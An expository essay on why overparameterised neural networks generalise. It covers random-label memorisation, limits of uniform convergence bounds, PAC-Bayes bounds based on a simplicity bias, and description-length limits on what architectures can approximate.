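Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were learning the pattern in the remaining true labels and memorising the random ones.

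Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2m+n$ weights can fit any labels on $m$ distinct inputs with $n$ coordinates. All the hidden neurons share one weight vector, which projects the inputs to $m$ different points on a line. Their biases make the first neuron active on all $m$ points, the second on all but the lowest, and so on. The output weights can then be chosen to fit one label at a time, starting from the lowest point, because each new neuron leaves the network's output at earlier points unchanged. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about 103,000 weights.

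The experiment also nearly measures Rademacher complexity, the average score of the best function in a class against random signs. Assigning $+1$ to five of the ten image classes and $-1$ to the other five turns random labels into random signs, and a network that fits every label scores 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, the best score on a single draw of 50,000 signs exceeds the average by more than 0.011 with probability at most 5%. The Inception architecture's empirical Rademacher complexity on these images is therefore at least 0.989, with 95% confidence. The inequality between Rademacher complexity and capacity gives a capacity of at least 47,500 bits on the 50,000 images.

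No bound calculated from only the architecture, the images and the number of examples can do much better. Such a bound has the same value whether the labels are true or random. Inception's generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so the bound must allow a gap of about 90 points in both cases.

### Could training use only a small part of the class?

Inception generalises even without regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions and might keep training from reaching most of the class. Its test accuracy was 85.8% without random cropping of the images or weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 89.1% with both. Regularisation also doesn't reliably prevent memorisation. AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay, but the larger Inception network still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with its regularisers on.

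The restriction could instead come from gradient descent and the data together. On real images, training might reach only a small set of functions. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training and test error for every function in a set at once, and it might give a useful bound for this small set. Norm-based bounds take this approach by considering only networks with small weights.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter examine the most favourable version of this idea in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They consider only the functions that training produces on samples from the given distribution, and construct a problem in which even this set is too rich for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

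In their example, each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. For a label $y=\pm1$, the signal is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$ and $m$ is the number of training examples. The noise consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal contributes $4y$ to the output on any input. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{m/D}$. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier mislabels about 0.004% of new inputs.

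On a training input, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds about $32y$ to the output. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels changes the output to about $4y-32y=-28y$, so the classifier gets every example in the reversed sample wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ can exclude some samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. If $\delta\le1/4$, the original and its reversal both remain with probability at least one half. Some remaining sample therefore produces a classifier with a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed sample, which also remains. The uniform bound must then be close to 1, even though every classifier in the set generalises almost perfectly.

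Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The theorem is limited because it relies on the classifier's error on the reversed sample being far higher than its true error, whereas a safety guarantee only has to rule out functions that look better than they are. Every classifier in the example has a low true error, so a bound in that direction alone would hold trivially. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds, but they point out that existing techniques control both directions, and they extend the result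 to PAC-Bayes bounds.

### Analysing a simpler substitute

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that does at least as well on new data and has few parameters. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on such substitutes. For a learned function $h$ and a substitute $g$, they write the generalisation gap as

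$$\big[\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}(g)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}(g)-\mathrm{err}_S(g)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}_S(g)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The other two measure what the substitution changes, and other arguments can bound them.

They illustrate this with a learner for strings of $2d$ bits. It mislabels a string only if the string is outside the training set and flipping all its bits gives a training string. With 40-bit strings and 1,000 examples, its true error is below one in a billion. But if it were trained on the same sample with every string's bits flipped, it would learn a function that mislabels nearly every example in the actual sample, so uniform convergence fails again.

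For each prediction, the substitute redraws the first $k$ bits of each training string at random and applies the function that the learner would have produced from the altered strings. This leaves the average true error unchanged, because the altered strings have the same distribution as the originals. With $k=20$, Negrea and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap at about 0.7 percentage points.

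The method shows that uniform convergence can still help explain generalisation when it fails for the learned function itself. However, these examples are simple enough that one can bound the true error directly, and applying the method to a real network still requires finding a substitute and bounding the other two terms. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks combine a simple overall decision boundary with tiny fluctuations around it. They suggest that compressing or randomising a network may remove these fluctuations, which could explain why the bounds are much better for modified networks than for the originals.

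### Giving functions unequal weight

Another approach keeps the enormous class but weights its functions unequally. The Occam bound weights them by code length, so a function with a short codeword keeps its generalization guarantee no matter how many complicated functions the class contains.

To generalize, a learner must treat some of the functions that fit its training data as more likely than others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple version of a No Free Lunch theorem that explains why. Of all the functions that fit a binary training sample, exactly half assign the label 1 to any given new input, so a learner that treats these functions as equally likely can only guess the label.

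For neural networks, a natural way to assign weights is to draw the network's parameters at random and let $P(f)$ be the probability that the result computes the function $f$. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that a random network fits the whole training sample, and draw networks until one does. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a PAC-Bayes bound for this procedure. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples, the average true error $\varepsilon$ of such a network satisfies

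$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac1{P(U)}+\ln\frac{2m}\delta}{m-1}.$$

The size of the class does not appear in the bound on the error. If a random network fits 50,000 binary labels with probability $2^{-1{,}000}$, the bound is 1.4% for $\delta=0.05$.

The same formula gives no useful bound for random labels. Each function fits exactly one labelling of the training inputs, so the values of $P(U)$ for all $2^m$ labellings add up to 1 and average $2^{-m}$. A random labelling is therefore very unlikely to have a $P(U)$ much larger than $2^{-m}$, and the bound is no better than guessing. Real labels can have a far larger $P(U)$ under the same architecture, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

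### Random networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with 7 binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, which can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions of its inputs. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the parameters and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to

$$\frac1{r\ln 2^{128}}.$$

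Under this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, so it needs a codeword of only about 6.5 bits, whereas a table of its outputs takes 128 bits. The $2^{64}$ most common functions make up a fraction $2^{-64}$ of the class but have half of the total probability. The probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws can reveal only about the first ten, so the rest of the range is an extrapolation.

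The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns a compression algorithm finds as it reads the table of outputs. They found that the network generalised worse when trained on more complex target functions.

But a property of ReLU networks other than their bias towards simple functions could still explain why they generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the strength of this bias. They replaced the ReLUs with tanh and drew the initial weights from wider or narrower distributions. Wider distributions make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which weakens the bias.

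The networks had 10 hidden layers of 40 neurons and were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. Networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 generalised much better on simple targets than networks with a standard deviation of 8. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A third learner, which picked uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

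The network with the wider distribution was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability is instead proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$, the functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. A learner with this weaker bias usually finds a complicated function that fits the data before it finds a simple one.

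In their most direct test of capacity, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and then gradually raised the limit. The uniform learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as the finite-class bound suggests. The error of the network with the strong preference hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target. Adding more complicated functions to the class increases its capacity but has little effect on a learner that seldom selects them.

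On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with wider initial weight distributions also generalised worse, as did deeper tanh networks. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the full probabilities for these larger networks. Changing the initial weights also affects how signals travel through a network, so the image experiments do not isolate simplicity as the cause.

### Typical networks that fit the data

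Large networks can be biased toward simple functions merely because many of their weights are redundant. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that a random network that fits the data typically generalises well if a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

A case with one hidden layer shows why. Suppose the large network is $A(20,100,1)$, with 2,201 parameters including biases, and each parameter takes one of 256 values with equal probability. A teacher network with 5 hidden neurons and 111 parameters generates the labels. The large network computes the teacher's function whenever 5 of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and the other 95 have output weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights. These conditions fix only $111+95=206$ parameters, so for any sample $P(U)$ is at least $2^{-8\cdot206}=2^{-1{,}648}$.

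With 100,000 examples, the bound on the average error is about 1.2%. The finite-class bound, which counts all 17,608 bits of the network's parameters, is 12.2%. If the network has 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 100, the finite-class bound becomes vacuous, but the bound for a typical network is still about 6%. Each extra hidden neuron adds 22 parameters, but this bound counts only 8 bits for it, because only its output weight has to be zero.

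Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar results for deeper networks. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of bits in the teacher, plus a smaller term that grows with the width of the large network. The theorem does not establish when real labels have a narrow teacher.

This argument also applies outside deep learning, as Andrew Gordon Wilson points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He recommends a flexible model class with a "soft" preference for simple solutions, rather than a small class that excludes complicated ones. For example, a high-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers of $x$ fits simple data with a simple curve, but can also fit noise. Wilson argues that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds already account for such models. He also argues that some behaviour often treated as special to neural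 networks occurs in simpler models, such as double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models grow.

The experiments support Wilson's view that the basic puzzle is not unique to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues found that kernel methods, a much older technique, can also generalise without regularisation on small datasets, and Mingard and colleagues note that these methods can memorise random data too. Wilson still thinks deep networks differ from kernel methods in their ability to learn useful representations.

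### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay may also favor simple functions. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the smallest weights with which a network can compute a function depend on the length of the shortest program for it. The theorem applies to looped transformers, which can run any program because they repeat the same layer as many times as necessary. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to some maximum size.

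For a network with weights $\theta_i$ and any fixed $p\ge1$, define the cost

$$N=\sum_i\left(\frac{|\theta_i|}\delta\right)^p.$$

With $p=2$, this is proportional to the quantity that weight decay penalises. As the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function grows, the smallest cost of any network that computes $f$ approaches

$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)},$$

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

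One direction of the proof turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the cost, so there are at most $N$ of them. Once unused neurons are removed, a program can record the position of each non-zero weight in about $\log_2N$ bits and the values of all the weights in a number of bits proportional to $N$, so $K(f)$ is at most about $N\log_2N$.

The proof of the other direction stores a program in the positions of the non-zero weights. If a matrix has $b^2$ entries, of which $k$ have the value $\delta$ and the rest are zero, the choice of positions can encode $\log_2\binom{b^2}k$ bits with only $k$ non-zero weights. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry, and the rest of the network runs the program. The logarithm appears in the theorem because each position encodes a logarithmic number of bits.

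The two sides converge slowly. For a program of a million bits, $K/\log_2K$ is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 non-zero weights. A different matrix size would reduce that count, but the theorem does not imply a close match at this scale.

The result also concerns a global optimum over all weights and over architectures of every width and number of attention heads. If the strength of weight decay suits the complexity of the task, the network that minimises training loss plus the penalty compresses the data, to leading order, as well as the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity. Gradient descent on a fixed architecture may never find this network. Inception also lost only 0.3 percentage points of test accuracy when Zhang and colleagues removed weight decay from training without random cropping. Explicit weight decay therefore can't be the whole explanation,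 although other features of training may also favour small weights.

The theorem also does not show that random looped networks favour short programs. Musat proves that if the weights are drawn independently, one of two problems arises as networks get larger. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output.

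### Simple in which language?

Any probability distribution over functions defines a code in which the most likely functions have the shortest codewords. Saying that networks favour simple functions therefore explains little unless simplicity is defined independently of which functions networks favour.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose a learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function $x$ fits, and so does

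$$x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

which maps 0 to 9. The first belongs to the class of all functions $a_1x+a_0$, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the class of all functions $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$, which also has 361 members. Capacity gives no reason to prefer one class to the other. Experience cannot provide the original reason either, because generalising from past problems to new ones is itself a learning problem and needs a preference of its own.

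The bounds remain valid despite this objection, because the PAC-Bayes bound holds for every prior chosen before seeing the data, including the distribution of random networks. The objection applies to the explanation of why $P(U)$ should be large for real labels, which requires the functions that networks favour to match the patterns in the world. Mingard and colleagues treat the success of deep learning as evidence for such a match, but the match was supposed to explain that success. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has access to. Their ideal learner, which no computer can run exactly, favours short programs that can use this information. Another method can predict better only to the extent that the method's code contains additional information about the data.

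### How much comes from gradient descent

In the theory of typical networks, parameters are drawn at random until a network fits the data, whereas real training adjusts them by gradient descent. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that the two procedures select functions with roughly similar probabilities. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found close agreement on several datasets and architectures. In their own 7-input experiments, they predicted the main features of what gradient descent found by multiplying the probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the sample.

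The agreement cannot be complete. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers varied a standard network's test error from a few per cent to nearly 100% by adding an "attack" dataset to training. Training can therefore find networks that fit the training data and fail on new data, even if ordinary training seldom does.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the ability of very high-capacity networks to generalise mainly to a bias towards simple functions that exists before training. They treat why some of these networks generalise better than others as a separate question, in which the optimiser, the architecture and the tuning all matter. They expect that the optimiser accounts for much of the recent progress in large language models, and they think that learning useful features helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

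## Targets that need more bits than the architecture can hold

Generalisation bounds limit the gap between training error and true error, but both errors can be high if the architecture cannot compute any function close to the target. Baldi and Vershynin raise this possibility in a remark at the end of their 2019 paper. They consider a target with description length $D$ and an architecture with a capacity of only $C<D$ bits. They state that no weights reproduce the target and that the best function the architecture can compute errs on more than $(D-C)/N$ inputs. They call this "easy to see" but do not prove it or define $N$. The claim holds if $N$ is $n$, the number of input bits.

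### Describing the target by its corrections

Let $h$ be the target, a function from $\{0,1\}^n$ to $\{0,1\}$. Let $g$ be the function in the hypothesis class that disagrees with $h$ on the fewest inputs, and let $E$ be the number of those inputs. A sender can describe $h$ to a receiver who knows the architecture as follows:

1. Number the $2^C$ functions that the architecture can compute, and send the number of $g$. This takes $C$ bits.
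2. Send the $E$ inputs on which $g$ is wrong, at $n$ bits each.

The receiver computes $g$ and reverses its output on the listed inputs, which gives $h$. The whole message has $C+nE$ bits, and the shortest description of $h$ cannot be longer, so $D\le C+nE$. Hence

$$E\ge\frac{D-C}{n}.$$

If $D>C$, then $E$ is positive, so no setting of the weights computes $h$.

The proof requires a code that allows such messages, and some codes do not. For example, a truth table uses 4 bits to describe any Boolean function of two inputs. This exceeds the 3.8-bit capacity of a threshold neuron, yet the neuron computes 14 of the 16 functions without error. Kolmogorov complexity meets the requirement up to a constant, because a fixed program can carry out the receiver's steps.

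The choice of code can change $D$ greatly. In *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, Vozmishchev (2026) encoded a formula that approximates a curve. The formula took 1,878 bits in a language with loops and 70,343 bits in the same language without them. Using the longer figure as $D$ could lead us to predict errors that a network need not make.

Small overheads also weaken the inequality. The sender has to round $C$ up to a whole number and tell the receiver how long the list is. Sending $E$ takes at most $n$ bits, because a threshold network can negate its output, so its best function errs on at most half of the inputs. If the receiver's program takes $c$ bits, then

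$$E\ge\frac{D-C-c-1}{n}-1.$$

The remark can therefore fail when $D$ exceeds $C$ by only a few bits. The architecture $A(n,2^n,1)$ computes every Boolean function of $n$ bits and has a capacity of $2^n$ bits. A universal prefix code must give some of these functions codewords longer than $2^n$ bits, because otherwise, by Kraft's inequality, it would have no codewords left for any other object.

The receiver must also know the architecture. Stating the layer sizes of $A(20,100,1)$ takes only a few dozen bits, and removing connections adds nothing, because functions with zero weights already count towards $C$. But someone who designs a network for a particular target can put information into its layout. *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces* (Gühring and Raslan, 2020) uses the fact that describing both the layout and the weights of a network with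 $M$ non-zero weights of $b$ bits each takes at most order $M(b+\log_2M)$ bits, however many layers and neurons it has.

### A random function of 20 bits

Listing the errors one by one wastes bits, because their order does not matter and no input appears twice. There are $\binom{2^n}{E}$ possible sets of $E$ inputs, so numbering these sets takes fewer bits. Ignoring overheads,

$$D\le C+\log_2\binom{2^n}{E}\le C+2^n\,b\!\left(\frac E{2^n}\right),$$

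where $b(p)$ is the entropy of a coin toss with bias $p$.

The difference is large for a random function of 20 bits, which almost always has a description length of about $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ bits. The network $A(20,100,1)$ has a capacity of at most 42,000 bits, which leaves 1,006,576 bits for corrections. At 20 bits per error, this means at least about 50,300 errors, or 4.8% of the inputs. The entropy bound requires $b(E/2^{20})\ge0.96$, which means at least about 401,000 errors, or 38.3%, because specifying a set of that many errors takes only about 2.5 bits per error.

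Allowing some errors reduces the size of the network required, but it must still be large. Computing every function of 20 bits exactly takes at least 2,497 hidden neurons. Approximating a typical one takes at least 2,295 with 1% errors and at least 1,326 with 10% errors.

Direct counting proves the same bound without any code. For each function that the network can compute, at most $2^{2^n b(p)}$ functions differ from it on a fraction $p\le\frac12$ of inputs or less. The network can therefore approximate at most a fraction

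$$2^{\,C+2^n b(p)-2^n}$$

of all Boolean functions to within error $p$. For $A(20,100,1)$ and $p=0.38$, this is less than one function in $2^{1{,}995}$. High error is thus the rule for Boolean functions rather than a property of a few specially constructed ones.

Rademacher complexity gives nearly the same number. If $S$ contains all $2^n$ inputs, the error of the best function in $H$, averaged over random targets, is $(1-R_S(H))/2$. Massart's lemma shows that $R_S(H)$ is at most 0.236 for this network, so the average error is at least 38.2%.

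The inequality is a case of rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study compression that allows a set amount of error. To recover all but a fraction $p$ of a long sequence of fair coin tosses, a code needs about $1-b(p)$ bits per toss. Here the sequence is the target's table of outputs, choosing the weights is the encoding, and the network is the decoder. With 42,000 bits for $2^{20}$ outputs, the rate is 0.04 bits per output.

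Shannon also proved that some codes come arbitrarily close to this limit as the sequence grows, but the functions of a network need not form such a code. $A(20,100,1)$ shatters a set of 1,400 inputs, so for a random target it can label all of them correctly and, on average, half of the others, which gives an error of 49.9%. The lowest error it can typically achieve therefore lies between 38.3% and 49.9%, and capacity alone does not determine where.

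### Errors on the inputs that occur

$E$ counts every input equally, while true error weights inputs by their probability, so the two can be very different. Suppose a target agrees with a simple function on every input that occurs and is random on all the others. Its description length may be close to $2^n$, but a network that computes the simple function has zero true error.

The argument still works if we apply it to the inputs that matter. Suppose only $m$ inputs occur, all equally often, and the target's labels on them are random. Describing those labels takes about $m$ bits, so the best function has an error rate $p$ with

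$$b(p)\ge1-\frac{C(S)}m\ge1-\frac Cm,$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that occur. With $C=42{,}000$, the error is at least 13.8% for 100,000 inputs and 2.3% for 50,000. For 42,000 inputs or fewer, the bound is zero. What counts is how many bits the target needs on the data, given the inputs.

### Simple functions that a network cannot compute

A network may be unable to compute a target even if the target's description is shorter than the network's capacity. Parity, for example, takes one line of code for any number of inputs. A threshold neuron with 1,000 inputs has a capacity of about 990,000 bits, yet it cannot compute parity. If we fix all but two inputs at 0, parity becomes XOR, which no threshold neuron can compute.

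For even $n$, we can find exactly how closely the neuron can match parity. A classical construction divides the strings of $n$ bits into $\binom n{n/2}$ chains. Each step along a chain changes one 0 to 1, and every chain contains an odd number of strings. If no weight is negative, the neuron's output switches from 0 to 1 at most once along each chain, while parity alternates at every step. The neuron can then be right at most once more than it is wrong on each chain, and so at most $\binom n{n/2}$ times more over all strings. If some weights are negative, replacing those inputs by their opposites makes the weights positive and either preserves or negates parity. Parity still alternates along each chain, so the same total limit applies to every neuron.

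For 20 inputs there are 184,756 chains, so the neuron makes at least

$$\frac{1{,}048{,}576-184{,}756}2=431{,}910$$

errors, or 41.2%. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least 10 inputs are 1, or its negation, attains this figure. With 1,000 inputs, the minimum error rises to 48.7%. The bound $(D-C)/n$ is negative in that case and gives no warning.

Adding one hidden layer makes parity computable. In $A(20,20,1)$, let hidden neuron $i$ output 1 when at least $i$ inputs are 1, and give the hidden neurons output weights $+1,-1,+1,\dots$ in turn. The weighted sum is 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number, so a threshold at $1/2$ gives parity.

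Adding hidden neurons does not remove the general difficulty unless the network can then compute every function. Given unlimited time, a short program can go through all Boolean functions of 20 bits in the order of their truth tables and find the first that $A(20,100,1)$ cannot compute. That function's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny. For any architecture that has a short description and cannot compute every function, the same construction gives a simple target that the architecture cannot compute.

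Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons can fit a given sample is NP-complete, so no efficient method works for every sample unless P = NP. Parity on an unknown subset of the inputs is especially hard for gradient descent. With squared loss, the gradient depends on the target only through the target's correlation with the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. There are $2^n$ parities of $n$ inputs, and the squares of their correlations with any one derivative add up to that derivative's mean square, so the correlation for a typical parity is only about $2^{-n/2}$ of the derivative's size, or one part in $10^{15}$ for 100 inputs. Yet if the labels contain no mistakes, solving linear equations finds the subset from little more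 than 100 random examples.

### Continuous targets

An exact description of a real-valued function on a continuous domain may need infinitely many bits, and a list of errors may be infinitely long. The metric entropy of the target class at a tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore replaces $D$.

Gühring and Raslan give the simplest version of the resulting bound. If a fixed architecture with $M$ adjustable weights of $b$ bits each can approximate every function in the class to within $\varepsilon$, its weights form a code of $Mb$ bits. So

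$$M\ge\frac{\text{bits needed for the class at tolerance }\varepsilon}b.$$

The same argument applies to architectures that vary with the target if we also count the bits that describe the layout. If the target class needs order $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$ bits and each weight has order $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, the network needs at least order $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}/\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ non-zero weights.

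The exponent depends on how error is measured. For functions of two variables with four derivatives, $\gamma=1/2$ if only the function's values must be accurate. If its first two derivatives must also be accurate, which can matter when solving differential equations, $\gamma=1$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the error 10,000 times smaller takes 100 times as many weights in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second. Gühring and Raslan construct networks that nearly match these lower bounds for several common activation functions.

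This approach builds on work relating a class's description length to a network's connectivity, the number of its non-zero weights. *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017) established a lower bound on connectivity for an arbitrary function class. In its numerical experiments, stochastic gradient descent came quite close to the best possible rate. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to ReLU networks whose depth grows with the required accuracy.

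These are limits for whole classes, and a single complicated-looking function can need far fewer bits. Elbrächter and colleagues start with a hat-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and build a sawtooth by repeatedly applying it to its own output. Each application takes three ReLUs and doubles the number of teeth. After 20 applications, the sawtooth has 524,288 teeth, but the network has only about 200 non-zero weights, and the same few values recur throughout. Networks can also approximate the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no derivative anywhere, with an error that falls exponentially in the number of weights.

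Mao and Xu prove an inequality that plays the role of $D-C$ for continuous functions. Let $e_k(T)$ be the smallest worst-case error with which $k$ bits can describe the functions in a target class $T$, and define $e_k(H)$ in the same way for the functions a network can compute. For every $k$, some target satisfies

$$\text{error of the best network function}\ge e_k(T)-e_k(H),$$

up to an arbitrarily small amount. To prove this, take a $k$-bit code for the network's functions and describe each target by the codeword of a network function close to it. The resulting error is at most the distance from the target to the network function plus the error of the code.

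For example, suppose a network has 100 weights of 16 bits each. We can specify any function it computes exactly with at most 1,600 bits, so $e_{1{,}600}(H)=0$. The 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ that start at 0 have an entropy of at least $1/\varepsilon-1$ bits, so $e_{1{,}600}(T)\ge1/1{,}601$. For at least one of these functions, every setting of the weights gives an error of at least about 0.0006 somewhere on the interval.

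Counting bits also changes comparisons between methods. For functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives, polynomials with $N$ coefficients achieve an error of order $N^{-r/d}$, whereas some deep ReLU networks with $N$ weights achieve $N^{-2r/d}$. But no method that stores $B$ bits can do better than order $B^{-r/d}$, which polynomials reach up to a logarithmic factor. Mao and Xu's analysis of the deep networks gives only $B^{-2r/(3d)}$ because they assume very precise weights.

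Deep networks can improve on that slower rate. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites a construction with about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2r)}$ weights of about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2r)}$ bits each, so the total is of the same order as the entropy. For $r=d$ and an error of 0.0001, ignoring constants, the deep network has 100 weights of 100 bits each, and the total of 10,000 bits matches the entropy. Depth thus allows fewer weights with more bits each, but it does not reduce the number of bits required for the class.

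Mao and Xu give a similar explanation for why shallow networks seem to avoid the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in difficulty as the number of inputs increases. They attribute the favourable results to the small number of bits needed to describe the targets, which are Barron functions (limits of weighted averages of single neurons). With 101 inputs and ordinary ReLUs, the entropy of this class grows at the same rate as that of functions with 52 derivatives.

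### Few parameters with unlimited precision

If the weights are arbitrary real numbers, the number of parameters places no limit on accuracy. Mao and Xu give a striking example, simplified from earlier work. Functions of the form

$$\theta_1\cos\!\big(\theta_2\cos\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor\big)$$

can approximate every continuous function on $[0,1]$ as closely as desired, although they have only three parameters. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

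For a large $\theta_3$, the rounding divides the interval into short pieces numbered $0,1,2,\dots$. The inner cosine assigns piece $j$ the number $\cos j$, and a sum of these numbers with integer coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero. As $\theta_2$ increases, the angles $\theta_2\cos j$ therefore eventually come close to any chosen combination of angles. The outer cosine converts these angles into the function's values on the pieces, and $\theta_1$ sets their scale.

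The right combination can take a very long time to appear. With 100 pieces and angles accurate to 1% of a full turn, there are about $100^{100}$ distinguishable combinations, so we should expect $\theta_2$ to need around 660 bits. Like the sine function with infinite VC dimension, this network stores a table in one number. With 64 bits per parameter, the three parameters hold at most 192 bits in total, so the worst-case error for the Lipschitz curves above is at least $1/193$, or about 0.5%.

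In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues found the exact minimum number of hidden neurons for approximation of this kind. For $d\ge2$ inputs it is $d+1$, for any number of layers and almost any activation function. Their network works like a lookup table:

1. The first hidden layer has one neuron per input. Each neuron rounds its input to a grid, and a weighted sum of the results gives the number of the grid cell that contains the point.
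2. The network adds this cell number to a very large integer, which stores the target's values on all the cells.
3. The activation function of the last hidden neuron extracts the value for that cell.

The activation function is intricate, but it counts as part of the known architecture because it does not depend on the target. To save space, the integer stores the change in value from one cell to a neighbouring cell. This change is always a whole number of rounding steps between $-2$ and $2$, so it takes about 2.3 bits to store.

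Suppose the target has two inputs and changes by at most as much as the larger change in its inputs. An accuracy of 0.01 requires a grid of 40,401 cells. The network has only three hidden neurons, but its integer has about 94,000 bits, or 28,000 decimal digits. Ten times the accuracy requires about 100 times as many bits. The number of bits matches the metric entropy up to a constant factor, and Cheng and colleagues prove that no activation function can improve on that growth rate for a network of fixed size.

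They checked their constructions in exact arithmetic on six functions, using integers with around 10 million bits. They acknowledge that the results concern what networks can represent, not what training can find. Gradient descent ordinarily uses floating-point numbers, which cannot store integers that large.

The same counting limits formulas that are not neural networks. Vozmishchev considers expressions built from arithmetic operations and the exponential function. For $L$-Lipschitz functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, the worst case takes between

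$$\frac1{16}\left(\frac L\varepsilon+\log_2\!\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+2\Big)\right)\quad\text{and}\quad435\,\frac L\varepsilon+12\log_2\!\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+2\Big)$$

bits. The lower bound holds for every description language, because it only counts how many functions short strings can name. The upper bound uses loops, and it is not known whether a language without them needs an extra logarithmic factor.

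### Typical continuous functions

A worst-case bound leaves open the possibility that only a few unusual functions need so many bits. Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, rule this out for many classes of smooth functions. For functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives, they construct a probability distribution over the class and choose a target from it at random. For any exponent $s$ slightly above $r/d$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, the probability that a given code with $R$ bits describes the target to within a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ is at most

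$$2^{\,R-a\,\varepsilon^{-1/s}},$$

where $a>0$ is a constant that depends on the class and on $s$. If the code has 20 bits fewer than $a\,\varepsilon^{-1/s}$, the probability of success is below one in a million, and each further missing bit halves this limit. The same distribution works against every code.

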